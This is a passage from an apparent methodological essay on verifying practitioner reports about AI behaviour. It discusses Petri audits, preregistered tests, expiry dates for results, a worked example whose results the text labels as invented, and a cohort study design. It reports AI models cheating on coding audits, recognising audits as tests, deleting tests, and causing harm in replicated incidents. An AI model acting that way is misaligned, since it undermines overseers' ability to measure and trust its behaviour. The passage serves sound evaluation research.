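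Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores were stable for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, but varied widely for those in between. Practitioners who each try the same unstable scenario once could easily report opposite results.

Neither tool can estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the chosen scenarios could provoke the behaviour. The tools are therefore better suited to checking claims like "the new version does this more than the old one" than claims like "this happens in 2% of conversations".

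Comparisons can also be noisy. *improving petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor invents a different environment in each run by default. If the tester removes a suspected cause and reruns the audit, the files and the simulated user change as well, so the tester should keep them fixed.

Models may also recognise an audit as a test. More realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible messages reduced this recognition by a median of 47% for Claude models. But some models then overlooked the planted opportunity to misbehave, which Anthropic thinks had become too subtle. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a realistic test may therefore only mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

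Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The audits' score on a measure of how well they pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is some reassurance about simpler audits of cheating, although even the improved audits could often be told apart from real use.

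The third version of Petri includes Bloom and has an add-on, Dish, that can run tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral. That should help when a complaint concerns one of Anthropic's own models.

### Formal tests and expiry dates

A claim that survives the rerun and matters enough should go to a preregistered test. Before collecting any data, the tester writes down the claim, the outcome, the number of runs and the analysis, and posts this plan somewhere that records the date. This prevents the tester from reading the answers and then choosing a definition of "careful" that favours the claim. The sample-size rule gives the number of runs. The tasks must be new to avoid the winner's curse.

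The published result should state the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. It should also have an expiry date. A sensible default is six months or the replacement of the model version, whichever comes first. *Toward Agentic Governance* similarly suggests repeating audits as providers change which model a name refers to. When Wang and colleagues ran their replications on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caused no harm in five cases where at least four of the earlier models had repeated the harm. Expiry doesn't make a result false, but nobody should rely on an expired result without rerunning the test, which takes little effort for anyone who has saved the original.

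### One tip, step by step

Florian Dietz, who tested the warning about modified inputs, has also posted a tip for prompts that will run many times. He recommends ending them by asking the model to note anything unclear or open to improvement in a separate feedback section. He says this "really helps", and that his mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, thinks more people should do it.

The post gives a sample wording and the context, an automated evaluation that Dietz was writing. It doesn't give the model, the settings, an example of useful feedback or the number of tries, so a tester would record these as unknown.

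"Really helps" could be an existence claim, that models sometimes find real faults in prompts, or an effect claim, that people who use the feedback end up with better prompts. A tester should also check whether asking for feedback changes the model's main answer or makes an evaluation look more like a test.

None of Venning's criteria clearly applies. A model can plausibly point out a contradiction in its instructions, but it may also invent faults when asked to find them. Hubinger's recommendation adds some credibility, but less than an independent report with a log would.

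The tip scores low on strength and moderate on novelty under SNIP. Its importance is also moderate, because one ambiguous sentence can spoil thousands of runs. Preventability is high, because fixing a prompt takes a minute. The tip therefore deserves a quick rerun, but not an urgent one.

The results in the rest of this example are invented. The tester takes ten prompts with a planted fault, such as two contradictory instructions about format, and ten that colleagues have checked and found clear. The first model identifies eight of the ten planted faults when the prompt includes the request, but mentions only one when a neutral sentence replaces it. Paraphrases of the request and a second model give similar results, so the existence claim holds.

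However, the first model flags 80% of faulty prompts and also 60% of the ten clear ones, so a flag by itself raises the odds of a fault by only a third. The author has to read the feedback and judge whether the fault is real.

The effect claim needs a formal test. Authors might improve any prompt just by looking at it again, so the comparison group must spend the same amount of time revising its prompts without the feedback. If about 75% of answers are correct, detecting a gain of ten points takes roughly 300 runs per group, spread over many prompts. Suppose that with this many runs, 78% of answers are correct with feedback and 74% without. The confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 11, so it remains unclear whether the feedback helps.

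The published entry would name both models and the date, and record that the request exposed most planted faults, produced many false alarms and had an uncertain effect on the final results. The entry would expire after six months or when the provider replaced either model. Until then, readers could reasonably use the request while drafting a prompt and remove it before the real runs, because the test didn't check the request for side effects.

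### Objections to the procedure

Triage will sometimes discard a rare but real signal. The first report that the contraceptive pill could cause heart attacks was unconvincing and would have ranked low on strength. But a team without a procedure also ignores most reports, usually the least noticeable ones. CIOMS says that prioritisation means reviewing all signals, some sooner than others. A team should likewise keep a low-ranking AI report in a searchable file and reopen it if a second independent report arrives.

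The team can also estimate how many real problems it misses by rerunning a random sample of the filed reports. If it checks 100 and none holds up, the rule of three puts the share of filed reports that are real below about 3%. In a file of 5,000 reports, that could still be 150 real problems, so the team should draw a separate sample from the reports that describe severe problems.

A long form will probably put people off, so the first message should require only what the reporter has at hand, and software should attach the version, settings and log automatically, with the reporter's consent. The team can ask for more if the report ranks highly. Fewer but better reports might be an improvement. If, hypothetically, a form cut the number of reports from 1,000 to 500 but raised the share with a usable log from 10% to 30%, the team would have 150 usable reports instead of 100. A company could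 test this by showing different forms to different users.

Anyone can also fake a report by editing a screenshot. Rerunning the prompt largely solves this for behaviour that occurs often, because testers can see the behaviour themselves without having to trust the reporter. The tester still has to read the whole prompt, since the reporter may have worked hard to elicit the behaviour. For rare behaviour, the developer may be the only one who can confirm that a session took place.

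Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than forgery. When Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available, they corrected 76, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. Only two contradicted their sources. One was based on a headline that said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. But these incidents were publicised, and anonymous posts may contain more fabrications.

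For the most part, only developers can check how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because only they know how many sessions took place. Outsiders can compare two versions of a model on the same tasks while both are available. For anything else, they can use flaw disclosure to ask the developer a precise question, such as what share of last month's programming sessions included a deleted test. If the developer doesn't answer, the claim remains untested.

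Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses internally before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During such a period, only staff and invited testers can make practitioner reports. Delaney and colleagues want developers to publish regular risk reports that cover cheating incidents and logs of observed misbehaviour, which would let outsiders learn of some of these incidents.

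### A cohort study of AI claims

A study that followed Venning's approach would select every AI claim from a given period, before anyone knew which were right, and track what happened to each. The closest existing study is by Wang and colleagues, who collected incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They reproduced the reported harm in 96 of 108 replications (89%).

The study's 89% reproduction rate isn't a confirmation rate for practitioner reports. The researchers favoured incidents with the most detailed sources, and all the incidents involved harm or a successful attack, so the study covers no prompting tips or complaints about quality. One harmful session was enough to count as a reproduction. In the main runs with five current models, 32 replications (30%) met the study's statistical standard, another 23 produced harm without meeting it, and 51 produced none.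 The rate reached 89% only after the researchers tried older models and revised some of the replications. They limited these changes to what the reports supported and applied them to the comparison runs too, but repeated attempts still make a reproduction more likely.

A successful replication also shows only that the suspected cause can produce the harm, not that it did so in the original case. The 12 failed replications don't disprove the original reports, because most of those reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step and the researchers had to guess.

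A closer equivalent of Venning's study would draw 200 testable claims at random from one month's posts on a few fixed sources, such as two forums and an issue tracker. Two people would classify each claim and apply the translated criteria without knowing whether anyone had since confirmed it. After a year, the researchers would count how many claims somebody had tested and how many of those the tests supported.

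Researchers should also test all 200 claims themselves in the first few weeks, before providers withdraw the models, because other people's follow-up might cover only a few of the claims. At the price Wang and colleagues paid, building the tests would cost about $660, though the runs and the researchers' time would add much more. If 37% of the claims held up, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Claims that nobody could test, because the post was too vague or the model was no longer available, would need their own category.

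The study could also test whether Venning's criteria predict which reports are right, which he wanted to do but could not with his own data. If claims that met at least one criterion held up much more often than the rest, teams could safely use the criteria to decide what to rerun first. If there was little difference, they should stop applying the criteria and spend the time on reruns.
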